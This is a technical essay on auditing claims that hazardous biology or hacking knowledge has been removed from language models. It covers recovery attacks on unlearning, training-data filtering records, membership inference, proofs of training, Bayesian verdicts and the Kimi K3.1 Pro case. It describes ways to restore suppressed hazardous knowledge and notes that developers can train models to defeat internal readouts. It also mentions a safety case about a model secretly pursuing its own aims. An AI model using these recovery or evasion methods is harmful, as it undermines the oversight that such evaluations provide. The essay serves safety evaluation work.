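In a test on 30 models trained with a set of invented facts and 30 trained without them, patching ranked a randomly chosen pair, one from each group, in the right order 97.1% of the time. The logit lens did so 92.7% of the time. In one unlearned model, the logit lens scored a fact as 80% erased, while patching scored it as 21% erased. Without a control, patching still ranked unlearned models in almost the same order, but a single score no longer had a clear meaning. The main comparison used one Llama model with 1 billion weights and facts about fictional authors,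 so it provides little evidence of how well patching would work on virology in a large model.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, asked whether a readout could predict recovery. They examined 398 public models that had supposedly unlearned facts about fictional authors. Their readout estimates which words a model's middle layers are leading towards and checks whether a forgotten name is among the top ten. It counts only questions where the model doesn't say the name. In 85% of the models, the names appeared in the top ten more often than in a control model that had never seen them.

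Models with stronger traces needed fewer fine-tuning steps to recover, with a correlation of −0.70. The correlation between trace strength and the number of facts recovered was only 0.35, and it was 0.18 among models that had passed the usual forgetting test, which are the ones an evaluator would most want to check. The readout could suggest that a model was easy to restore, but it was no better than chance at identifying whether a particular fact was still there.

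*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) also reports strong correlations between internal traces and the success of later attacks, in models with up to 7 billion weights. But a developer can train against a readout. When Song and colleagues did this, their trace score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, while the share of facts that returned after fine-tuning rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. A readout that finds no traces is therefore better evidence if the developer didn't know the evaluator would use it.

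### What the weights cannot show

The weights don't contain a list of the training documents, and Casper and colleagues classify checks on training data as impossible with weight access alone. Even if evaluators could prove that the knowledge is missing, they couldn't tell from the weights whether the developer had filtered the training data, distilled the model or used very thorough unlearning.

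No known test certifies that knowledge is absent either. Yang and Yeung's test passed 322 unlearned models, but only 28% of them were shown to be as close to a reference model that never learned the material as two such reference models are to each other. The standard varies because retraining a reference model on the same data gives slightly different probabilities each time. In theory, a developer could also hide a behaviour so well that no practical inspection of the weights would find it.

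### When weight access changes the verdict

Weight access often adds little to a finding that knowledge is present. Unrestricted fine-tuning on ten harmless samples recovered hazardous knowledge from all three of Łucki and colleagues' altered models, and one update was enough for most of Che and colleagues' models. Removing directions or deleting weights confirmed that the knowledge was there but wasn't needed to reach that conclusion. Fine-tuning on harmless text was also enough to tell the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models from the circuit-broken ones.

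Full weight access can change the verdict when fine-tuning is restricted or gives an ambiguous result. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test of hazardous knowledge and stays there after fine-tuning on Wikipedia through a developer's service. An evaluator with the weights then deletes 1% of them, and the score rises to 55%, while the same procedure does not raise a control model's score. The model had the knowledge, and either the service or the developer's hardening had hidden it. If the score instead rises to 55% only after training on virology papers, the model may have learned the answers from the papers. A fixed change to the model's activations that restores the same answers without training would be evidence that it already had the knowledge.

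Weight access also matters when every test comes back negative. With the weights, an evaluator can try many kinds of training, activation changes and deletions that recover knowledge from known unlearned models. If the score stays flat under all of them and the model still writes well about other science, that is much stronger evidence of missing knowledge than a flat score from a restricted service alone. Unrestricted fine-tuning would provide much of that evidence, but it wouldn't let the evaluator test for suppression without training the model.

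## Checking the training record

Filtered, distilled and thoroughly unlearned models can produce similar test results, so no test of the finished model can confirm a claim about how it was trained. Cen and Alur (2024) similarly conclude in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that query-only audits cannot determine whether a developer followed best practices.

An evaluator can still use the model's outputs to refute a developer's claim about what was in the training data. If the model recites a long passage from a paper the developer claims to have removed, that passage was in the training data in some form. To confirm such a claim, the evaluator needs the developer's records and some reason to believe them.

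### What the records need to contain

"We filtered out dangerous biology" could describe very different filters. O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter combined a search for 6,178 terms with a classifier. In the final training stage, it removed 4.96% of the documents with the classifier's threshold at 0.0105 and 2.02% with the threshold at 0.5. An evaluator therefore needs the term list, the classifier and the threshold used in each training stage.

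Developers can easily publish the share of documents they removed, but that figure is hard to interpret. In the team's tests, only 44% to 58% of the documents that the word search flagged dealt with sensitive biology. A developer that reports removing 5% of its data may have removed almost every hazardous document, or it may have removed mostly harmless ones, such as veterinary papers.

The miss rate matters more. In the same tests, the word search caught about 98% of the sensitive documents, but about nine in ten of the sensitive documents were scientific papers or machine-written rewrites of papers. The rest were web pages that the search had already flagged, so none of those pages could count as a miss. The search could miss a much larger share of the sensitive material in ordinary forum posts or lecture notes. The web data was also in English, so the 98% figure can't be applied to other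 languages.

Tests on synthetic documents can be a misleading guide to how well a classifier filters real training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared several classifiers on documents that language models had written for the purpose. The best had an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect). But when the team added this classifier as a second step in filtering real training data, the resulting model answered hazardous questions slightly more accurately than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. An evaluator should ask for miss rates measured on the actual training data, broken down by language and type of document.

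The records also have to cover everything after the main stage of training. Academic papers supplied 23% of the tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' final stage, and the word search flagged 9.36% of the documents in that stage, slightly more than in the main stage. Many developers also train on synthetic text, which other models wrote. If the developer filters its web data before generating the synthetic text, any virology lesson in that text goes unfiltered. The records should name the models that wrote the synthetic text and show whether the developer filtered it.

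### Three levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of information that a developer could give evaluators about its training data. They call information "dual-use" if it has both harmless and harmful applications. The conclusions in the last column follow from what each level contains, but are not theirs.

| Level | What the developer discloses | What an evaluator can conclude |
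|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Excluded topics and sources, dual-use topics left in, subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training | What the developer claims to have filtered, and so which subjects to test |
| Substantial | Share of the data with dual-use information, estimates of how much got past the filters, breakdown by language and by medium | Roughly how much hazardous text remained, if the developer's figures are right |
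| Comprehensive | Detailed composition, rules for selecting and filtering data, methods for producing synthetic text, controlled searches of the dataset | Whether the figures are right for the dataset that the evaluator can search |

In a controlled search, the evaluator queries the dataset without taking a copy. Of the three levels, only the comprehensive one lets the evaluator catch a mistake or a lie about how well the filter worked. That level also carries the most risk for the developer, because a leak could show competitors how the developer chooses its data. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no frontier company appeared to have gone beyond the minimal level.

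### Estimating how much got through

With the substantial level of disclosure, an evaluator can estimate how many hazardous documents remained. All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer starts with N = 1 billion documents, of which a share h = 0.02% is hazardous, and its filter misses a share m = 2% of those. The number remaining is

R = N × h × m = 1,000,000,000 × 0.0002 × 0.02 = 4,000

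Suppose the developer measured the 2% miss rate on English scientific papers, but a fifth of the 200,000 hazardous documents are in other languages or informal formats, where the filter misses half. The filter then misses 160,000 × 0.02 = 3,200 papers and 40,000 × 0.5 = 20,000 other documents. The total of 23,200 is nearly six times the first estimate and about the same as the number of sensitive papers (24,453) from which O'Brien's team built their filter.

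The evaluator might check this by reading a random sample of what the filter kept, say 10,000 of the remaining 950 million documents. If she finds nothing hazardous, the rule of three puts the hazardous share below 0.03% at 95% confidence, or 285,000 documents. There were only 200,000 hazardous documents before filtering, so a clean sample of that size can't rule out that the filter removed none of them.

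A targeted search of the original, unfiltered data works better. The evaluator could use a method the developer didn't use, such as looking for citations of known sensitive papers, to collect 1,000 documents that she judges hazardous. If 116 of them are still in the filtered dataset, the filter probably missed between 10% and 14% of the hazardous documents. This works only if the developer kept the unfiltered data and lets her search it, and if her search doesn't favour documents that the filter catches easily.

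The estimate counts documents, but one detailed protocol may matter more than a thousand news stories. Evaluators still need to test the model even if the count is low, and a high count is a good reason to test it harder.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

An evaluator without training records might test the model itself to find out whether it trained on a particular hazardous paper. These tests, called *membership inference*, usually rely on a model's tendency to predict text slightly better after training on it. The main difficulty is estimating how well the model would have predicted the paper without that training.

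Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran an experiment in which they knew which of the test documents a model had trained on. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion weights, and swapped in some new documents. They chose these at random, one from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. The official model had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the swaps, so its predictions showed how well the model would have predicted each document without the swaps.

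No outsider has such a good comparison model for a commercial system. Even with it, the main test identified only 3.8% of the new documents that the model had seen once, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen ones. A refined version identified 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each source raised the two figures to 16.5% and 31.4%. Tests that used no comparison model did little better than chance.

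Suppose an evaluator applies the main test to 1,000 hazardous papers, 20 of which slipped past the filter. On average, the test would flag fewer than one of the 20 and about ten of the other 980, so more than 90% of the flagged papers would be false alarms.

Training on related text also causes false alarms. Banaei and colleagues found that arXiv papers they never inserted still became easier for the model to predict, by 0.042 nats per token, because it had trained on similar papers. Inserting a paper added only another 0.023. A model trained on many harmless virology reviews might therefore appear to have trained on the hazardous papers too. Rezaei and Liu (2022) had already found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that such tests often flag texts that closely resemble those a model trained on.

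Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To use a positive result as proof, the evaluator must know how often the test comes out positive for a model that wasn't trained on the text, and she can't retrain a large model without the text to find out. Even when researchers train many comparison models, the results are modest. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) did this for models with up to 1 billion weights in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. In practical settings, their test ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it less than 70% of the time (chance would be 50%).

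The evidence is much stronger for whole collections. In Banaei and colleagues' set-up, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at the usual 5% significance level. It took 14 pairs when the comparison model had read the data in a different order, and 87 when the comparison model was the public checkpoint from before the final stage. Repetition also helped, and the test caught most papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. An evaluator therefore has a better chance of detecting that a developer never ran its filter than of finding the few papers the filter missed. She would still need similar papers that she knew were absent from the training data.

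Zhang and colleagues regard three kinds of evidence about a model's training data as sound: training text extracted from the model, watermarks in the data, and specially made texts called canaries. An evaluator could adapt canaries to test a filter. She would add harmless documents containing invented facts to the raw data, written to look hazardous enough for the filter to remove. If the finished model's answers contained those facts, some of the documents must have got through. The developer would have to agree to this before training began.

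### Proving which data a model trained on

A developer could show evaluators a clean dataset and train on a different one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to detect this. The developer gives the evaluator the training data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints saved during training. It must also have computed the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, from the data itself:

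s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The d's are the documents, ∘ joins the fingerprints together, and s_rand is a number the developer chooses. Changing one character in one document produces a completely different order, which makes it impractical to train on one dataset and then find another that fits the same checkpoints.

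The evaluator then checks that each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the text it should have just read, since models briefly overfit to recent data. She can also retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next and see whether she gets nearly the same weights. The new checks use about 1.3% of the original training computation, not counting the retraining.

The method is weakest against undeclared data, because the evaluator can't check predictions on documents she doesn't know about. In the team's experiments on GPT-2, an early and very small language model, retraining exposed even small additions, but only if the evaluator retrained the stretch of training that contained them. Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss a modest addition within a few stretches. Secretly putting back the 23,200 documents from the invented example would add only about 0.002% to the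 dataset. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data isn't known in advance.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the developer keep records during training. At every weight update, a program fingerprints the data, the weights and the state of the training algorithm, then adds the fingerprints to a signed chain. It also replays randomly chosen updates to check that they match the record. For a model with 2 billion weights, this made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times the memory.

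A verifier can then check whether a given text was in the training data. To test a filtering claim, the verifier must be able to detect a developer that falsely says it left a text out, which is possible only with access to both the training data and the model. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the signing program, which runs on the developer's own machines. The search matches fingerprints of exact text, so it would not find a translation or a paraphrase.

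Cryptography could in theory keep the training data private during an audit. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit. The developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and then answers auditors' questions with further proofs. An evaluator could find out how many documents contain two terms from a list without reading any of them.

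The obstacle to proving how a model was trained is the computation required. Liu and Sharma cite an earlier proof system that needed just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that proving the whole training process takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. They instead prove how well a finished model predicts texts that the auditor chooses, which could support a claim about the weights but not about how the model was trained. Secure hardware that records what it runs would need less computation, but *OVIG* (2026) calls it an incomplete safeguard because attackers can exploit the chips or the computers that host them.

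If the records don't cover every step up to the released weights, the developer has to show that it did no other training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes accounting for every job on the developer's chips until the total matches the chips' capacity. Its companion, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), acknowledges that such records don't show what happens in data centres without the special hardware.

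### What developers have disclosed

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in the model card for its open-weight models that it had filtered their training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing filters from GPT-4o. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly filter their data but "who knows if they do it" (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements by several developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that none described precisely what the developer had filtered, how it had done so, how much it had filtered, or how it had judged the result.

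Chen and colleagues later gave more detail about Anthropic's experiments, including their classifiers and the threshold they chose (0.939). They reported that filtering lowered a medium-sized model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only the points above the 25% expected from guessing. They did not report what share of the data the filter removed or say that any released Claude model was trained on data filtered this way. An outsider could hardly have detected the effect with queries, because a drop of 2.9 points is well within the usual error in predicting a model's score from its general ability.

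Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, later explained why the company had decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that removing only very specific information had relatively little effect, and that removing enough to matter would probably have made the models much less useful for science. He gave no filter rules, percentages or scores.

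Anthropic in 2025 and Moonshot in October 2026 published scores with and without filtering. Outsiders can look for the effect those scores show, but the scores don't give them a training record to check. O'Brien and colleagues released their training data, filtering code, models and many intermediate checkpoints, so anyone can search the data for hazardous documents and rerun the filter. To confirm that this data produced those weights, an evaluator would still have to repeat at least part of the training.

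## Combining the results into a verdict

An evaluator may now have query scores, fine-tuning results, tests on the weights and some of the developer's records. Suppose comparison with another model has already ruled out general weakness. Four explanations remain for why the model doesn't show hazardous knowledge. The developer may have trained it to refuse, made it unlearn the subject by one of the common methods, removed the subject durably, or filtered the training data. *Durably removed* means that this model, or an older one whose outputs it learned from, once had the knowledge, but further training restores it about as slowly as the same training would teach it to a model trained on filtered data.

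### What each test should find

The table gives the expected result in each case. A result marked ≈ also appears in at least one other row, so evaluators can't use it to tell those rows apart.

| True state | Good queries | Benign fine-tuning | Held-out-fact training | Weight tests | Complete, honest records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | High score | Score is high ≈ | Held-out answers are right ≈ | Simple changes bring answers out ≈ | Hazardous text kept, refusal training added |
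| Ordinarily unlearned | Near guessing ≈ | Score usually jumps to high ≈ | Most held-out answers return ≈ | Simple changes bring answers out ≈ | Hazardous text kept, unlearning added |
| Durably removed | Near guessing ≈ | Score stays flat ≈ | Held-out answers stay near guessing ≈ | Nothing helps more than in a control model ≈ | Hazardous text kept, in this model or its parent, then a removal step |
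| Filtered | Near guessing ≈ | Score stays flat ≈ | Held-out answers stay near guessing ≈ | Nothing helps more than in a control model ≈ | Hazardous text removed before every stage |

Evaluators can use good queries to detect refusal, and fine-tuning and weight tests to tell whether a model still has the knowledge or lacks it. If the model lacks it, they can tell only from the records whether the knowledge was durably removed or filtered out of the training data.

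Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, show how alike those last two can be. They trained a model with 800 million weights on general text plus about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Their method puts most of what the model learns about each subject into a separate small module, which the developer can later delete. With modules deleted, the model resisted retraining on about 500,000 tokens of the missing subject roughly as well as a filtered model did, whereas a model that had unlearned the subjects after training recovered most of what it had lost. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related technique, tested on Wikipedia's biology articles. A developer who deleted a virology module could truthfully say that the model lacks virology, but if the developer claimed to have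 filtered the training data, none of the tests on the model would reveal that the claim was false.

A model can retain more hazardous knowledge when the claim that its training data was filtered is true than when it is false. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the training documents by subject, the filter missed the unlabelled ones. The filtered models then predicted restricted text as well as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for models with deleted modules.

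Some cells are less certain than the table suggests. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models recovered more when the new training text shared the forgotten text's sentence structure than when it shared its topic. A score that stays flat after training on Wikipedia articles is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than one that stays flat after training on harmless text phrased like the hazardous material.

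Weight tests can also wrongly suggest hidden knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues optimised disturbances to their filtered models' activations, multiple-choice scores on hazardous biology rose surprisingly far, but fill-in scores did not. They suspect the models had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who used only multiple-choice questions might have accused an honest developer.

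Comparing internal features is more reliable when evaluators have a model retrained without the material. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026), unlearned models differed internally from retrained ones, and the more they differed, the less similarly they behaved under later training. Restoring the missing features and removing the leftover ones brought that behaviour closer to the retrained model's. Adding random features instead of the missing ones helped less, which suggests that the specific differences partly cause the fast relearning.

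### A worked example

A result helps an evaluator choose between two explanations to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for arguing that a system is safe, applies this standard to all evidence. It also notes that people usually find it easier to estimate how likely a result is if a claim is true than how likely the claim is given the result. To estimate how likely a result is under each explanation, an evaluator can run her test on models with known histories and count how often each kind of model recovers the missing knowledge.

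Bayes' rule then combines the results. For each state s,

P(s | result) = P(s) × P(result | s) / Σ P(t) × P(result | t)

where the sum covers all four states t. All the numbers in this example are invented. The evaluator starts with the probabilities in the second column. The model scores at guessing level under good queries, and then its score does not recover after benign fine-tuning.

| True state | Starting probability | Chance of guessing-level score | After queries | Chance of no recovery | After benign fine-tuning |
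|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0.4 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| Ordinarily unlearned | 0.2 | 0.7 | 33% | 0.1 | 5% |
| Durably removed | 0.1 | 0.7 | 16% | 0.9 | 23% |
| Filtered | 0.3 | 0.7 | 49% | 0.95 | 72% |

For filtering, the first step gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is 49% of the four products' total of 0.428. The second step gives 0.21 × 0.95 = 0.1995, which is 72% of the new total of 0.2767.

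The probability that the weights lack the knowledge, because the developer either filtered the data or durably removed the knowledge, is now about 95%. The probability that filtering is the cause is only about 72%, and that figure depends mostly on the starting assumptions. Filtering began three times as likely as durable removal and ended 3.2 times as likely. If the evaluator had started with probabilities of 10% for filtering and 30% for durable removal, the same results would still have led to a 95% probability of absence, but a 25% probability of filtering.

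A second benign fine-tuning test with the same result, even if fully independent of the first, would raise the probability that the knowledge is absent to over 99%, but the probability that the developer filtered the training data only to 77%. A clean search of the training data would be much stronger evidence of filtering. If the chance of finding no hazardous material is 90% when the developer filtered and 10% otherwise, one such result would raise the probability of filtering from 72% to 96%.

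Similar tests are not independent. When Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 65 unlearned models, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success. Fine-tuning on biology papers produced results unlike those of any other attack, while benign fine-tuning produced results much like those of the prompt attacks that need no access to the weights. An evaluator learns more from one attack of each type than from several of the same type.

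The same problem arises in software testing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, under cautious assumptions, any number of further passed tests may add little or no confidence. The assessor first needs other evidence against the pessimistic explanations for the passes. When testing a model for missing knowledge, one such explanation is that the developer hardened it against the specific kind of fine-tuning used in the tests.

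If the example gave an unlearned model a 0.5 chance of staying flat after benign fine-tuning, instead of 0.1, the probability of absence would fall from 95% to 79%. Other assumptions matter less. Some refusal training can push multiple-choice scores close to guessing, so the evaluator might raise the chance that a refusing model scores this low from 0.02 to 0.7. The probability of absence would still be 93%, because benign fine-tuning usually exposes refusal. She would do better to find out how often her fine-tuning misses well-hidden knowledge.

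*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) takes the more sceptical position that failure to elicit an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence of its absence, because nobody can tell whether the elicitation was good enough. For a narrow body of facts, evaluators can partly address this by testing their elicitation methods on models in which those facts are known to be hidden, but they can't run this check for an unlearning method they have never seen. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which concerns hacking ability, suggests setting cautious thresholds to allow for abilities that fine-tuning misses.

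The 95% also depends on assumptions outside the calculation, for example that the questions represent the subject and that the comparison model is fair. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. Reaching 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% confidence in each component. With 95% in each, and independent doubts, overall confidence would be only 70%.

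For these reasons, the calculation is more useful to the evaluator than to her readers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) weighed evidence in a similar way when they reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They published no point estimates, because the likelihoods were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who did the weighing found that it made them examine the evidence carefully, but that its outputs were not directly useful.

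### Wording the report

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues instead graded the evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation that the model did poorly on DeepMind's stealth tests, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth that would matter in use. The evaluator in the worked example could similarly report strong evidence that the weights lack the tested knowledge and weak evidence that filtering is the reason.

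What evaluators can conclude in a report depends on their access to the model. These sample sentences describe a model that passes every test, and their figures are invented.

| Access | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Query-only | "We found no sign of this knowledge under these methods. The model may lack it or may be hiding it." |
| Fine-tuning | "Training on harmless text and on related facts recovered none of the held-out facts. The same training restored most of them in two models known to be unlearned." |
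| Weights | "Recovery took at least 4,000 steps of training on relevant text, about as many as in a model that never learned the subject." |
| Weights and training data | "We also searched the training data and found what the developer's account of its filter would lead us to expect. We did not confirm that this data produced these weights." |

If ten harmless samples restore the score, the report can simply say that the model contains the knowledge.

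The phrase "at least" applies only to the training methods and data that the evaluator tried. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, show how to report such a figure. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, then fine-tuned the models on the removed proteins. They counted a model as recovered once it matched an unfiltered model of the same size on the same measure. Because they tested the models only at intervals, they give a range, from the last check at which a model had not caught up to the first at which it had. The most expensive recovery took between 12 and 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47–79. Their smallest models had already recovered by the first check, so for those they give only an upper limit.

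The evaluator should also decide in advance what would change her mind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, recommends stating which scores would count as strong evidence for or against an ability and whether the testers chose those scores before the test. It also recommends reporting which safeguards were active, what would prove the conclusions wrong, and where people disagreed about the results. If some details are too dangerous to publish, an independent body can see them and vouch for them in the report.

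In their sample text, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A score of 60% or more is only a reason for further testing. That threshold suits a claim about a dangerous skill but would be far too lenient for a claim about missing knowledge, because a model that scores 59% on a four-option test may know nearly half the answers.

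### Which mistake costs more

An evaluator can clear a model that still has hazardous knowledge, or report hidden knowledge in a model that lacks it. Which mistake is worse depends mainly on how the developer releases the model.

If the developer hosts the model, wrongly clearing it is serious but often reversible, as long as the developer keeps its other safeguards in place. Deeb and Roger point out that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, not removing it. A false alarm means that the developer keeps restrictions it doesn't need and some biologists get worse help. The developer can reduce this harm by giving trusted users more access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model consult a restricted library of sensitive papers for these users.

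If an evaluator wrongly clears an open-weight model, its release can't be undone. A false alarm delays or prevents a release that could have helped researchers and companies, but the developer can run more tests and release the model later. Wrongly clearing the model is therefore the worse mistake in most cases, although a long delay to a very useful model also does harm.

If wrongly clearing a model is k times as bad as wrongly holding it back, the evaluator should clear it only when the probability that the knowledge is present is below 1 / (1 + k). If k were 4 for a hosted model and 99 for open weights (both numbers are invented), the limits would be 20% and 1%. The worked example left a 5% probability that the knowledge is present, which is low enough for hosting but five times the limit for open release. If hardened unlearning is a serious possibility, that probability is 21%, which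 is above both limits.

For open weights, even a correct finding that the knowledge is absent does not settle whether release is safe. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the full fine-tuning runs in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing. They say this is enough to reverse the filtering, but the filtered models had not caught up with the unfiltered one by the end of those runs. The estimate also leaves out the cost of collecting suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues think could be tens of thousands of dollars.

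Mistaking durable removal for filtering makes little immediate difference if the model resists retraining as well as a filtered one would. It matters more for the developer's next model, because if the evaluator credits a filter that never worked, the developer may rely on it again and skip the step that removed the knowledge.

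## A filtering claim tested in public: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI published scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the security data it had removed. Outsiders could then test the hosted model and, later, its weights. Hacking knowledge is harder to isolate than the biology studied in most filtering research, because breaking software takes many of the same skills as writing and debugging it.

### Why Kimi K3 scored low

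K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage it completes toward a working exploit. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any code they choose. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder.

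K3 did not reach the last stage on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20. Given this result, K3's true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 7%, far below the leading models' rate of about one in two. In a second test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The leading models reached step 28.5 on average.

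K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals don't explain these results. The distillation hypothesis in The Decoder draws on an accusation by US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot trained K3 on outputs from Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little about exploits.

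The scores fit that account, but they would look much the same if Moonshot had copied nobody and had only given K3 little practice at hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai, another Chinese developer, deliberately added security data and rewarded its model for finding flaws, and how the model's skill rose as training continued. A developer that skipped this step would probably end up with a model that is worse at hacking.

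K3 may also have had the knowledge and used it unreliably. The security company Irregular tested its own copy of the model. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short technical tasks, including browser exploitation and memory corruption, but K3 solved none of the hardest open-ended tasks. Irregular concluded that K3 seemed to trail the best closed models less in basic security knowledge than in keeping a long operation on track. This counts somewhat against the distillation account but doesn't refute it, because a model trained on few examples of completed long attacks might fail in the same way.

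The institutes' set-up is another reason for doubt. They could run only selected tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They also capped each attempt on the simulated network at 100 million tokens, which could hold back a model that writes a lot before it acts.

An evaluator could test the distillation account without Moonshot's training records by asking K3 factual questions about exploits. If the missing answers were the cause, K3 should score lower on these questions than its general ability predicts.

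### What Moonshot removed

In October, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows the main stage. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the blog's section on hacking. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as it scaled up post-training, and it identified two sources. One was security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between the main training and the final tuning. The other was security tasks in the reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

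Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test, which *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the launch, calls xdev-bench-hard. Each task concerns a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's defences switched on. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a build without the removal and 33.3% for the earlier K3.

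K3's 33.3% on Moonshot's test and its 32% on ExploitBench measure different things. K3 completed an exploit for a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test, but it never completed one on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress. K3 therefore had some of the ability in question before Moonshot removed anything, and its failures on V8 did not show a general inability to write exploits.

Without the removal, further training raised the score by 57.2 points. The removal took back 9.5 of those, or about a sixth.

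Even that modest effect may rest on very few tasks. Constantin also gives Moonshot's figure for a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7%. The four scores match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the removal changed the score by two tasks. If two equally good builds had six failures between them and their results were independent, the failures would split four to two or more unevenly about two-thirds of the time. With 210 tasks, a percentage gap at least this large would arise by chance only about once in 200 comparisons. Both builds attempted the same tasks, so the true uncertainty may be smaller, but an evaluator should first ask how many tasks there were.

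Counting the best of three attempts may also make the effect look smaller than it is. If all the tasks were equally hard, 90.5% within three attempts would mean a success rate of about 54% per attempt, and 81.0% would mean about 42%. That is a drop of more than a fifth, compared with about a tenth in the published scores. These figures are rough because real tasks vary in difficulty. Scores for single attempts would be more informative.

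It is also unclear whether the two builds differ only in the data removal. Maier describes the other build as a checkpoint trained without the removal, which sounds like an otherwise identical model. Park calls it the checkpoint from before the removal, which could be an earlier stage of the same project. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) calls it "a similar version". If the two builds also differed in how long they trained, that could account for part of the 9.5 points.

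### Data removed after the main training

Maier and Park both say that Moonshot removed data from mid-training and reinforcement learning, and Park notes that Moonshot did not repeat the main training. K3.1 Pro therefore inherited whatever K3's base model learned about exploits in the main training. AsiaOne's report that Moonshot removed data from "the training corpus" could give the impression that K3.1 Pro was never trained on text about hacking.

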